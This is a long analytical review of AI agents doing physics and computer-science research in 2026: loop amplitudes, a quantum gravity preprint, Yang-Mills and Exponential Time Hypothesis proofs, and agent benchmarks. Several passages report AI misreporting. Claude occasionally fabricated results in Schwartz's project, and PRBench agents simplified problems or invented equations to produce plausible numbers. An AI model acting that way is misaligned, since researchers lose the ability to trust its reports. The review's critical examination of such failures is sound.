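The claim that people contributed so little is harder to check. Anthropic paid von Hippel for the guest post that tells the story, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026). In 4gravitons' *It Got to My Field*, he says that he signed no agreement with the company, that it could only propose light edits, and that he has not seen the agent's logs. He found the account believable because Anthropic's staff could look up details when he asked and because it fits what he has seen such agents do. The model is also on sale, so other physicists can try similar calculations and would soon notice any exaggeration. But without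 the logs, nobody outside Anthropic can say how often the agent went wrong or how it came to drop an approach.

### What people supplied

People supplied the problem. Von Hippel's challenge grew out of a June conference in Dixon's honour, where the physicist Anastasia Volovich called nine loops a benchmark for measuring any "AI takeover". People had also developed the method, which von Hippel calls a clear recipe, improved and explained over several papers. Dixon thinks Claude may now understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except him and his co-authors. He and his colleagues also supplied a way to check the answer.

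Von Hippel chose a problem like this because he thought he knew how much computing nine loops would take, whereas nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it. He expected an agent to need a new technique that avoided most of the work. It didn't, because about a thousand dollars was enough for the existing method. His challenge instead tested whether an agent could implement a very intricate procedure without making a fatal mistake, and it could. The calculation had been held back more by a shortage of skilled labour than by a shortage of processors. Kyle Cranmer, who works with Dixon, said he wished the group had been able to put the time and resources into it.

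Song He and two colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached nine loops at almost the same time. On 17 September, they published the core data for the six-particle amplitude from two to nine loops. GPT-6 had worked out some of the constraints, but the researchers built the overall framework themselves. Von Hippel says the group obtained most of the result with much less help from AI than Anthropic used. Nobody has reported how long the group spent, so the two efforts can't be compared in hours. Still, the problem was clearly within reach of a few experts with some help from AI. Claude's run stands out because nobody with that expertise had to direct it.

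It is also a favourable case, because Anthropic had asked Claude to pick the problem it was most likely to solve, and von Hippel says the company happened to pick one that was particularly easy to verify. His list also included a question about gravity at seven loops in N=8 supergravity, and extending calculations for gravitational waves or particle colliders by one loop, which would be more useful in practice. He has advised Anthropic to contact the scientists concerned before it attempts any of these, partly so that it understands the problem and has a plan for verifying the answer.

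Even so, he doesn't think an agent could have done this six months earlier. Dixon considers carrying out such a complicated recipe a great success for language models, but he is waiting to see whether they can propose new physical principles before people do.

### A year's calculation in two weeks, under supervision

At the end of 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, tried to get the best models to produce a whole paper from one prompt. They "all failed pitifully", he writes in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026). He then supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through the same calculation. It took two weeks instead of the year he thought it would normally take.

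The calculation is about the C-parameter, which describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. It is zero when the particles fly apart in two opposite directions. Three particles can produce a value of at most ¾, and higher values require at least four. The simplest approximation therefore has a sudden step at ¾, which physicists call a Sudakov shoulder. Near the step, the usual series stops working because each new term has an extra factor like αL², where α is the strength of the force and L is the logarithm of the distance from the step. If α is 0.1 and L is 5, that factor is 2.5, so the terms grow instead of shrinking. "Resummation" means finding the pattern in the largest terms and adding them all at once.

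In the prompt that failed, Schwartz asked Claude to derive a formula that makes this possible, compare it with earlier results, check it numerically against a collision simulator called EVENT2, and produce a final plot with uncertainties. He considered the task a problem for a second-year graduate student. Under the rules he set for the second attempt, he could send Claude only text prompts. He couldn't edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could show it calculations by other companies' models.

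The project took 270 sessions, 36 million tokens and more than 52,000 messages, according to Claw Times. Over two weeks, that would average one message every 23 seconds, day and night, so most of them must have come from the agent and its tools. The paper, about 20 pages long, went through 110 versions.

Schwartz stressed that the work required extensive supervision and repeated verification, Digital Watch reports in *Claude Opus 4.5 used in supervised theoretical physics research workflow*. This was partly because Claude occasionally fabricated results, according to BestHub's *Harvard Physicist Uses Claude 4.5 to Write a Top‑Journal QCD Paper*. A fabricated result is worse than an algebra mistake because it can remove the check that would have revealed the mistake. If an agent falsely reports that its formula agrees with a simulation, the physicist has to repeat the comparison or know the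 subject well enough to be suspicious.

Schwartz says this may be the most important paper he has written, "not for the physics, but for the method". By his own estimate, his two weeks of work replaced a year of a student's time, but only because an expert was directing it. A student would also have learned the subject during that year.

By contrast, a one-sentence prompt was enough for the nine-loop run about eight months later. Better models explain part of the difference, but it is also easier for an agent working alone to detect its mistakes in the bootstrap, because a mistake there tends to leave the equations without a solution. Schwartz's project included a derivation in which a plausible but wrong step would still lead to a formula and a plot, and he had to find out whether they were right.

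### A short formula for gluons

Harvard's Andrew Strominger and three other physicists brought OpenAI a problem that had no established method of solution. A gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on which way it spins around its direction of motion. Physicists had long believed that the amplitude without loops is zero if only one gluon in a collision has negative helicity. The four had noticed an exception when all the gluons travel almost parallel to one another. They could work out the amplitude for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions ran to dozens of terms, and they had tried for a year to find a simple formula for any number, according to *Код мироздания в руках машины* on the Russian site Newsinfo.

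Alex Lupsasca, one of the four, also works at OpenAI. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the four-gluon case in about 20 minutes, Newsinfo reports. It moved on to five and six gluons, reduced a 32-term expression to a few lines, and then proposed a general formula in a minute or two. An internal OpenAI model proved the formula in 12 hours. The physicists spent another week going through the proof in detail, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

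This kind of problem suits a language model well because it involves finding structure in long symbolic expressions, and anyone can immediately test a proposed formula against the cases already worked out. The 12-hour proof matters more than the guess because agreement for four, five and six gluons doesn't prove that the formula holds for seven.

Lupsasca calls the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Anthropic (2026), which competes with OpenAI, gives people more of the credit. It argues that the main result is that the amplitude isn't zero, which would have been interesting even without the simplified formula. This is fair, since the physicists had found the loophole themselves. Nobody can say how much labour the models saved, either. Strominger said that the team might have thought of a clever trick the next day, or never.

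At least one other group has had similar help. Zihan Zhou and Nima Arkani-Hamed found a general formula for a geometrical object that describes water waves with help from Claude, and Zhou presented the formula at the same amplitudes conference.

### The sign of a coefficient

iXBT's *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (2026) describes how a physicist used an internal research model at Anthropic in November 2026 to calculate a number that theorists had wanted since 2003. In a certain kind of curved space, a hot gas of particles gives way to a black hole as the temperature rises. Many theorists use a correspondence that describes the same change without gravity, in the N=4 theory used in the nine-loop calculation. In that theory, the change is a transition in which bound quarks and gluons begin to move freely. Physicists knew that this transition is abrupt when the force is strong, but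 not whether it is still abrupt when the force is weak.

The answer depends on the sign of a coefficient b. In a simplified form, the energy that decides which state wins is

F(u) = au² + bu⁴

The quantity u is zero while the particles are bound and grows as they become free, and a falls through zero as the temperature rises. The system settles where F is lowest. If b is positive, the lowest point stays at u = 0 until a turns negative, then moves away smoothly. If b is negative, F peaks at u² = a/(2|b|) while a is still positive, and then falls. Other terms in the full theory stop the fall at some larger value of u, and the system eventually jumps from zero to that value.

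Claude found that b = −1.481 × 10⁻³ λ², where λ measures the strength of the force, so the transition is abrupt at weak coupling too. The three special points of F also match the three states in the gravitational picture. The bound state corresponds to the gas, the top of the hump to a small, unstable black hole, and the state beyond it to a large, stable one. The calculation doesn't show that the transition stays abrupt at every strength between weak and strong.

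Getting b takes a three-loop calculation. Several copies of Claude worked on separate parts, and another coordinated them. They checked results with independent programs and methods, and reproduced known results for parts of the theory. In one block of the calculation, some coefficients came from a single method. By the preprint's estimate, any error there would be too small to change the sign of b.

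The conclusion depends only on the sign of b, so b could be off by 50% and the transition would still be abrupt. But if b is the sum of large positive and negative contributions, leaving one out could reverse the sign, and programs that share the omission would still give the same answer. The physicist who set the task checked the result in known special cases, but no independent expert has reviewed it. It is therefore less secure than the nine-loop amplitude, even though the calculation has only three loops. The 23 years since 2003 are weak evidence of the calculation's difficulty, because nobody has reported how much of that time anyone spent on it.

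### Fifty problems of a day each

In a test in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems, each about a day's work. The problems were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have remembered the answers. The result doesn't show that the model could carry out a project that takes a person a year.

The decay calculation would take 200 working days. If an agent had a 98% chance of getting each day's work right and nothing caught its mistakes, it would get all 200 days right about 2% of the time. Fifty problems are also too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 99.95%, so the chance of 200 correct days in a row could range from practically zero to about 90%.

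With a reliable check at the end of each day, the agent would need only about four extra days on average. A project like the nine-loop calculation, where errors show up sooner, is closer to this case than one where an error made in March isn't visible until October.

The FrontierPhysics benchmark allows a rough comparison because its projects took people about 140 hours each, or 17.5 working days. An agent with a 98% chance of success per day should complete about 70% of them, but no model passed more than 27% of its attempts. Chance and different grading standards could explain part of the gap. A daily success rate of 93% would produce a pass rate of about 27%, and a test with 50 problems can't rule that out.

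More of it probably arises because someone has already chosen the question in a day-long problem, stated it precisely and made sure a person can answer it in a day. The two physicists had no such assurance when their method failed after eight months. They had to judge whether the remaining integrals would take a week, take a winter or be impossible, and a set of separate problems doesn't test that judgment.

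### Labour, running time and checking

| Calculation | Human work replaced | Agent running time | What people did | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-loop amplitude | Not measured; Dixon's group had been stuck since 2023 | Several days | Set the problem, developed the method, told the agent to continue | Two weeks by Dixon |
| Schwartz's resummation | About a year, by his estimate | Not reported separately; the project took two weeks | Guided and corrected the agent throughout | Part of the two weeks |
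| Gluon formula | Not measured; a year of failed attempts to simplify it | Minutes for the formula, 12 hours for the proof | Found the loophole and worked out small cases | One week, including writing the paper |
| Phase-transition coefficient | Not measured; open since 2003 | Not reported | Set the task and checked special cases | No independent review yet |

Only Schwartz estimated the human labour he replaced, and his agent also needed the most guidance. Two weeks instead of a year is about 26 times faster in calendar time, but this compares a professor's two weeks with a student's year. For the nine-loop amplitude, the agent needed almost no guidance, and the labour it replaced is unknown. It was probably months of expert work, given how long a strong group had been stuck, but Dixon and his colleagues had other projects, and He's group got most of the way with some help.

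Checking took longer than the agents' work in both cases where the two times are known separately. The week of checking for the gluon paper was 14 times as long as the 12-hour proof, though the physicists also slept, taught and wrote during that week. Better tools for testing answers would shorten the checking, but faster agents would not. Dixon's group had spent years building such tools before Claude gave them a nine-loop amplitude to test.

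## Physics claims that a calculation cannot settle

No one has tools like Dixon's for testing a theory of quantum gravity. On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford University who also works at OpenAI, posted a preprint that proposes such a theory. He worked on it with GPT-6 Astra for months and used about 400 million tokens, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). That is about 11 times as many as Schwartz's project used. The preprint is 83 pages long, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), and roughly 30 of those pages are appendices and references.

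Dixon could test the nine-loop amplitude because everyone agrees on the theory it belongs to. Chandrasekaran is proposing a theory, which could be wrong about gravity even if all his algebra is correct.

### What Chandrasekaran claims

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. To turn it into a quantum theory, physicists usually start with a fixed spacetime and treat gravity as small ripples on it. They call the quanta of these ripples gravitons. This approach works at low energies, but more precise calculations produce infinities that the standard methods can't remove.

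Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, avoids choosing a fixed spacetime. He takes two events, one after the other. Light spreading out from the first and light converging on the second enclose a region called a causal diamond. Einstein's equations constrain what can happen on its boundary. He solves these constraints in the classical theory, which leaves fewer independent variables, and then turns those variables into quantum operators. To describe a larger region, he joins neighbouring diamonds by summing over all the states they could share on their common boundary, and he argues that each of these sums is finite.

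As a check, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and vanish on the boundary. He gets a finite formula, although expanding in powers of G, the strength of gravity, before doing the sum gives an infinity. A much simpler integral behaves the same way:

∫₁^∞ dk / (k(1 + Gk)) = ln(1 + 1/G)

The answer is finite for any positive G, but expanding in powers of G first gives a leading term equal to the integral of 1/k, which is infinite. An infinity can therefore come from the expansion rather than the quantity itself. However, many different formulas have this property. For example, replacing Gk with G²k² leaves the same infinite leading term but gives ½ ln(1 + 1/G²) instead. For G = ½, the two answers are about 1.10 and 0.80. So although a theory of gravity needs finite answers, getting them does not show that they are correct.

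### Why recovering known results is not enough

Chandrasekaran also recovers results that physicists already accept. One is the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, S = A/4, which relates a black hole's entropy S to its horizon area A in Planck units. Another is the coefficient of a small logarithmic correction to that formula for large, non-rotating black holes, which the physicist Ashoke Sen had found by a different method. Finally, Chandrasekaran derives Einstein's equations, with their first quantum corrections, as the low-energy limit of his theory.

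Failing these tests would count heavily against a theory, but more than one theory can pass them. Chandrasekaran points out that string theory also reproduces general relativity at long wavelengths. The logarithmic correction is a stricter test because it is a specific number, but he knew the number beforehand. Someone who revises a derivation many times with an agent can unintentionally keep the version that gives the expected answer. Nobody has shown that this happened here, and only a line-by-line check of the derivation could rule it out.

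For this reason, physicists give more credit to predictions than to explanations of known results. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), which appeared five days before the preprint, illustrates the difference with general relativity. The theory explained a drift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. It also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, which astronomers tested during the 1919 eclipse.

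Chandrasekaran argues that the theory has two new consequences: a causal diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states, and its area can take only discrete values. But the theory currently offers nothing measurable, according to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*. It also covers only space without matter, and the argument that states exist inside the diamond uses a step described as heuristic in a footnote.

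### Oppenheim, Woit and other critics

The most detailed criticism is *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* by Jonathan Oppenheim (2026), a physicist at University College London. He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but thinks the preprint "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. His main objection is to the general method, canonical quantisation, which starts with a classical theory and turns its variables into quantum operators. Physicists who tried this with gravity got stuck in the 1980s. Oppenheim thinks Chandrasekaran solves none of the big problems from that time, sidesteps a few, and assumes away or omits the rest.

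One of those problems is that the order of multiplication matters in quantum theory. For a particle with position x and momentum p, the quantum operators satisfy xp − px = iħ, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The classical expression x²p² could become either xp²x or ½(x²p² + p²x²), which differ by ħ². The classical theory doesn't determine which to use, and different choices can lead to different quantum theories. Chandrasekaran has an appendix on Weyl ordering, a standard rule for making this choice. The rule settles the ordering, but someone still has to justify using it for gravity.

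Oppenheim also objects that a quantum theory built this way need not have general relativity as its classical limit. Chandrasekaran claims to have derived that limit, at least for certain initial states, so checking his derivation could settle this disagreement. Another objection is harder to settle this way. In general relativity, the laws don't depend on the choice of coordinates. A critic cited by iXBT says Chandrasekaran adopts this requirement as an axiom without proving that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms. If no such theory exists, the results he derives from the axioms don't apply to any consistent theory.

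Oppenheim works on a rival theory, so he is not a neutral referee. He also asked Claude to examine the preprint, and it listed more than ten problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. An expert has to check those objections too, because a model can produce convincing but wrong objections as easily as it can derivations.

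Woit objects to reading the preprint at all. In the comments under *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), he calls it "worthless slop". When a reader replied that it seemed clearly written, Woit answered that he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail. He thinks this one differs only in that a machine wrote it and the company paying for it has published misleading claims about physics. This is a reasonable argument for expecting the theory to fail, but it doesn't identify a mistake. Some outlets also report that he called the preprint a "publicity stunt", a phrase he had used for a different OpenAI claim.

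Chandrasekaran does not appear to have replied publicly to his critics. Exame reports that he has described his role as choosing the question, setting the physical assumptions and judging which answers matter, while agents develop calculations and try alternatives. He also said that people have to judge whether a result is legitimate when formal tools can't verify it.

The preprint is better evidence about how much research work AI can do than about gravity. According to Rzeczpospolita, Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, thinks the work in it would have taken years before AI. If he is right, one expert and an agent can now produce a theoretical programme of that size in months. Physicists could take much longer to find out whether any of it is correct.

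### OpenAI's field theories in four dimensions

On 26 October, a month before the preprint, OpenAI claimed that its models had proved the existence of certain interacting quantum field theories in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. A computer could partly check this claim. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026) quotes the announcement, which lists quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and the strong force, and "a unified completion of the Standard Model". The work also covers pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains the fields that carry forces but no matter. A model wrote the Yang–Mills proof by 9 September and the QCD proof by 18 September, and OpenAI finished the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof on 16 October.

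Theories of the kind that Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954 describe every fundamental force except gravity. In *Yang-Mills Exists*, von Hippel (2026) explains that physicists are satisfied with these theories but mathematicians are not. To mathematicians, such a theory "exists" only if someone can construct it without approximations and show that it obeys a list of axioms. Doing so is one half of a Clay prize problem. The other half, which OpenAI's proof does not address, is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

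Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI left the release of the physics material to a group of outside experts, who would also write the explanations and receive the academic credit. Nobel laureate David Gross chairs the group, whose other members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They withheld the 1,147-page proof because they first wanted "to be convinced that it is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication.

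The five physicists on the committee had reason to be careful, because a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had just found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the paper published with it. Hansen still thought the code probably contained a solution. For Yang–Mills, the committee compared the formal definitions with the standard ones and the Lean proof with the written one. On 10 November it said it was satisfied that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. It published about a million lines of Lean, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

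The committee's most useful finding concerned the theorem's statement rather than its proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, say that the theorem OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Satisfying axioms of this kind isn't enough, because a theory whose particles never interact can also satisfy them. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof. Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers developed the main techniques in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told The Economist (republished by Mint) that he believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

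In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit (2026) disputes that OpenAI's proof solves half of the prize problem. He quotes a passage in the problem statement that excludes "weak-existence" proofs unless they also establish further properties of the theory, such as a mass gap, and he thinks OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind. The committee's stronger tests may answer part of this objection, but Lean can't be used to determine whether they meet the conditions of the prize. Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone" that probably won't change how physicists work.

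On 25 November the committee released everything else it had, including the material on QCD and a theory called SU(5), and marked each item as unassessed. It still thinks a short check before release is valuable, but decided that the physics community should set such a policy. Woit read the existing assessments and found them highly incomplete. He objects most strongly to the phrase "completion of the Standard Model", because the SU(5) construction has no Higgs field and does not explain how the forces come to differ. If he has described it correctly, even a flawless formal proof would not support OpenAI's description.

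He was more positive about a related preprint by Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist on a one-year visit to OpenAI. Particles such as the electron behave differently from their mirror images under the weak force, and for fifty years physicists have struggled to put such particles on a lattice, the grid of points they use to define a theory exactly. Craig chose an approach that Martin Lüscher worked out in 1998 for a simpler case, and Astra led the proof that extends it. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit (2026) notes that Craig wrote large parts of the 123 pages himself, had Astra check some of the work in Lean, and had apparently never written about lattice theories before. The preprint is far easier to assess than a new theory of gravity because it addresses a mathematical question with a known starting point.

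### Agreement with published data

Physicists can test an agent on experimental data more easily by giving it a problem with a published answer. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (March 2026), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues gave Claude Code public collision data from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, and from ALEPH and DELPHI, two detectors that recorded their data at CERN in the 1990s. The agent selected the relevant collisions, estimated how many other collisions looked similar, calculated the uncertainties, extracted a measurement and drafted a paper. It did this for measurements of the electroweak force, the strong force and the Higgs boson.

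The agent worked with a harness called Just Furnish Context, which gave it earlier papers, written guidance on methods and the field's conventions, and reviewer agents that challenged each stage. People focused their supervision on the point where the analysis first used the real data, after tests on simulations. Expert reviewers of the results found the reports "indistinguishable from a report produced by a junior graduate student". The team doesn't present the measurements as new science.

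Around the same time, researchers at Peking University got a much worse result with a benchmark called PRBench. They gave agents published physics papers and asked them to write the simulations and reproduce the numbers. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3, scored 34% on an index that combines understanding of the paper, correctness of the code and accuracy of the results. No agent reproduced a full numerical result within the required accuracy, although all of them passed the test of understanding the paper.

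The mistakes included wrong signs and indices. In one task, an agent had to model a nucleus in which every particle affects the forces on the others, but it solved a textbook equation for a single particle in a fixed field. In another, it replaced a paper's older formulation of the strong force with the modern one, then misread the symbol for the tension between quarks. The agents usually assumed that a program was correct if it ran without an error message. When they noticed a wrong result, they sometimes simplified the problem or invented equations that gave plausible numbers.

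Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how they defined success. Moreno and colleagues asked whether experts found a whole analysis credible, while the Peking University team required specific numbers. One wrong step can make a simulation's final number wrong, but a report on the simulation might still impress a reader. The 34% score has a similar weakness, because an agent earns part of it for understanding the paper.

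The agents in the two studies also had different help. Particle physicists share software and conventions, and their analyses are very similar, so a harness can supply most of what a newcomer lacks. Simulation papers, by contrast, often omit the numerical method, and there are few public examples to learn from. In the Peking University harness, one agent coordinated and another wrote the code, but neither checked the other's work. The studies also used different models, and both predate GPT-6 Astra, so neither result is a good guide to current agents. A fair comparison would run the same model on both sets of tasks, with and without reviewers.

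A correct number can mislead when the answer is already public, because an agent that has read the earlier literature may know roughly what it should find and stop looking for mistakes once it gets there. Human analysts have the same problem, so they hide the real data from themselves until their method is settled. A new measurement would be a stronger test, but there would be no published value to compare it with. The institute behind the particle physics study says an analysis can take up most of a doctorate, largely because of the programming. Agents could save much of that time, but physicists would still have to decide whether to believe an unexpected result.

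### More preprints for the same reviewers

Woit noticed in 2026 that physicists were posting significantly more high-energy theory preprints each month, which he attributes to language models. He had not heard of many important new results among them. The timing supports his explanation, but we can't tell from a monthly count which papers a model helped write, or whether those papers are worse than the rest.

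Referees don't reliably stop bad physics papers. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit describes a *Physics Letters B* article based on original work by GPT-5. The journal had already published it by the time Oppenheim, a physicist, realised that it was nonsense, which took him a while. An error can therefore survive peer review and still take an expert some time to find, though one case can't show how often this happens.

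More submissions would make this worse even if referees stayed as careful as they are now. Suppose they accept 90% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones. If a journal receives 100 of each, 90% of what it publishes is sound. If agents raise the number of unsound papers to 400, referees have to read two and a half times as many papers, and the sound share of what they accept falls to 69%. It would probably fall further if the extra reading tired the referees.

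In mathematics, readers can take a Lean proof of an important new statement as a sign that the paper contains something worth the effort. Woit points out that a preprint like Chandrasekaran's has no such sign. He advises physicists to ignore long, unreadable texts from language models and wait for a short paper that explains a new idea clearly. That would save referees much time, but someone with a correct 83-page theory would have to find a short explanation before anyone checked the long one.

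## Algorithms, proofs and large programs in computer science

On 26 October 2026, the day it announced its four-dimensional field theories, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly any computer can solve certain logic puzzles. Unlike a theory of gravity, the claim has an exact mathematical statement, and OpenAI published a Lean proof with it. Agents have also found faster algorithms by searching for a higher score, and have rewritten a half-million-line program. Each of these results needs a different kind of check.

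### What the hypothesis says

A 3-SAT problem has n on/off switches and a list of rules, each about at most three switches. A rule might require that switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on. The problem is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Checking one setting is easy, but there are 2^n settings, or about 10^30 for 100 switches. Before October 2026, the best algorithms with a proven time limit needed about 1.31^n steps, or 2^(0.39n), which still grows exponentially.

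Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego proposed in 1999 that this kind of growth is unavoidable. Their hypothesis is that for some constant d above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in time 2^(dn). If d were 0.1, the work would have to roughly double with every ten extra variables. Hundreds of papers build on the hypothesis by showing that a fast algorithm for some other problem would also give a fast one for 3-SAT, so the other problem must be hard if the hypothesis is true.

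To refute it, someone has to beat 2^(dn) for every d, however small. OpenAI's manuscript describes a single algorithm that is supposed to do this. Apart from smaller factors, its running time is at most

2^(C · n · ln ln n / √(ln n))

where C is a constant that the manuscript doesn't give. Dividing the exponent by n leaves C ln ln n / √(ln n), which shrinks towards zero and so eventually falls below any d. It shrinks very slowly. If C were 1, it would be about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for 10^100 variables.

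The algorithm also counts the settings that obey every rule, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. It is still far too slow to settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in the field. Settling it this way would take an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

### Counting solutions by changing the problem

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of the two methods in OpenAI's manuscript with a problem small enough to check by hand. The problem has three switches and two rules: switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight possible settings satisfy both rules.

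If the rules had no switch in common, one could count the solutions of each rule separately and multiply. For 100 switches that fall into two separate groups of 50, this would mean trying 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100. Here both rules use switch 2, so the problem doesn't split. The algorithm therefore changes the second rule gradually. Wherever that rule uses the value of switch 2, the algorithm substitutes

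(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3

At T = 0 this is the original problem. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the problem splits into a part with three solutions and a part with one, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. Between these values of T, the total is 5 − 2T. Given the total at T = 1 and the slope, −2, an algorithm can calculate the correct answer at T = 0, which is 5.

For larger problems the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm needs its value and rates of change at several points. Large problems never split completely, so the rules of one group may still depend on a few summaries of another, such as how many of its switches are on. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries, and using fewer points means calculating more rates of change. Most of the proof shows how to keep all of this work well below 2^n at once. The manuscript's best limit on running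 time comes from the other method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

### Why test runs can't confirm it

Fast runs of the algorithm on example problems would not refute the hypothesis, which concerns the hardest problems of every size. Commercial programs already solve some 3-SAT problems with millions of variables because those problems have a structure that makes them easy. Timings also can't show what happens as n grows without limit, since any finite set of measurements is consistent with both a very small d and no d at all.

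In this case there may not even be good timings to report. Dias and Lima calculate that with C = 2, the general time limit beats trying all 2^n settings only above about 10^32 variables. With C = 3, the threshold is about 10^126, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They also worked out the constants in the proof for problems with at most a fixed number of rules per switch, and found that it guarantees no gain until the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the problem too large for anyone to write down.

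The algorithm might run faster than its guarantee, but the claim doesn't depend on that, and only a proof can establish a claim of this kind. Anthropic announced its own refutation within hours of OpenAI's, with the same limit on running time, and its algorithm is no more practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates, using a simplified model of the computation required, that neither Anthropic's algorithm nor any close variant can help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

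### The Lean proofs and the expert group

According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI says that its model found the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and that Lean verified it the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the manuscript but still refutes the hypothesis. The manuscript's best limit therefore rests on the written proof.

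Stefan Szeider of TU Wien expects the proof to hold up, but he told reporters that someone still has to check that the formal statement is the right one. This is harder than for the Riemann hypothesis, where the statement came from a shared library and specialists had already examined it. A statement about running time needs a definition of a computer and of what it can do in one step. If the definition allowed arithmetic on numbers of any length in a single step, very fast algorithms for 3-SAT would exist, but this would not show that real machines can solve 3-SAT quickly. Someone should also compare the paper with the formal proof, because the Navier–Stokes paper did not match its Lean code. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's explanation for that mismatch is that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

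Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising the review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and asked OpenAI for all the raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the three signed no secrecy agreement and receive no pay.

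The review was still under way when Dias and Lima wrote, and they assumed the proofs were correct. By November, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, were treating the hypothesis as refuted. This is reasonable because the two companies each published a Lean proof, so the hypothesis could still be true only if both formal statements were wrong or Lean failed on both. Having two written proofs adds less assurance, because Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* describes them as almost identical, and similar proofs can contain the same mistake.

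Proofs without a Lean version deserve more caution. OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three of them a day later, because a sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his area, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

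### What the models did and what people did

Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an internal research model found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's model reached its result the same day, a coincidence that Impagliazzo called a complete shock. Anthropic's paper lists "Claude (Anthropic)" as its author, and OpenAI's manuscript lists only "OpenAI". The description "without human input" may leave out, for example, who chose the problem, how many attempts failed and how people set up the run. Geekweek reports that three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof more readable before the company published it.

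Nobody can work out a success rate from the announcements either. A model that refutes one famous hypothesis after attempting five problems is much more capable than one that had to attempt five thousand. The advisory panel of mathematicians that OpenAI helped set up wants companies to publish how they select problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

Most researchers believed the hypothesis and spent the 27 years since 1999 using it rather than trying to refute it, so those years don't measure the labour that the models replaced. The proof is about sixty pages long. An expert who already had the main idea might have needed months to complete it, and an expert without it might never have succeeded. The result is therefore strong evidence that models can find new ideas in this field, but weak evidence that they can keep a project going for years.

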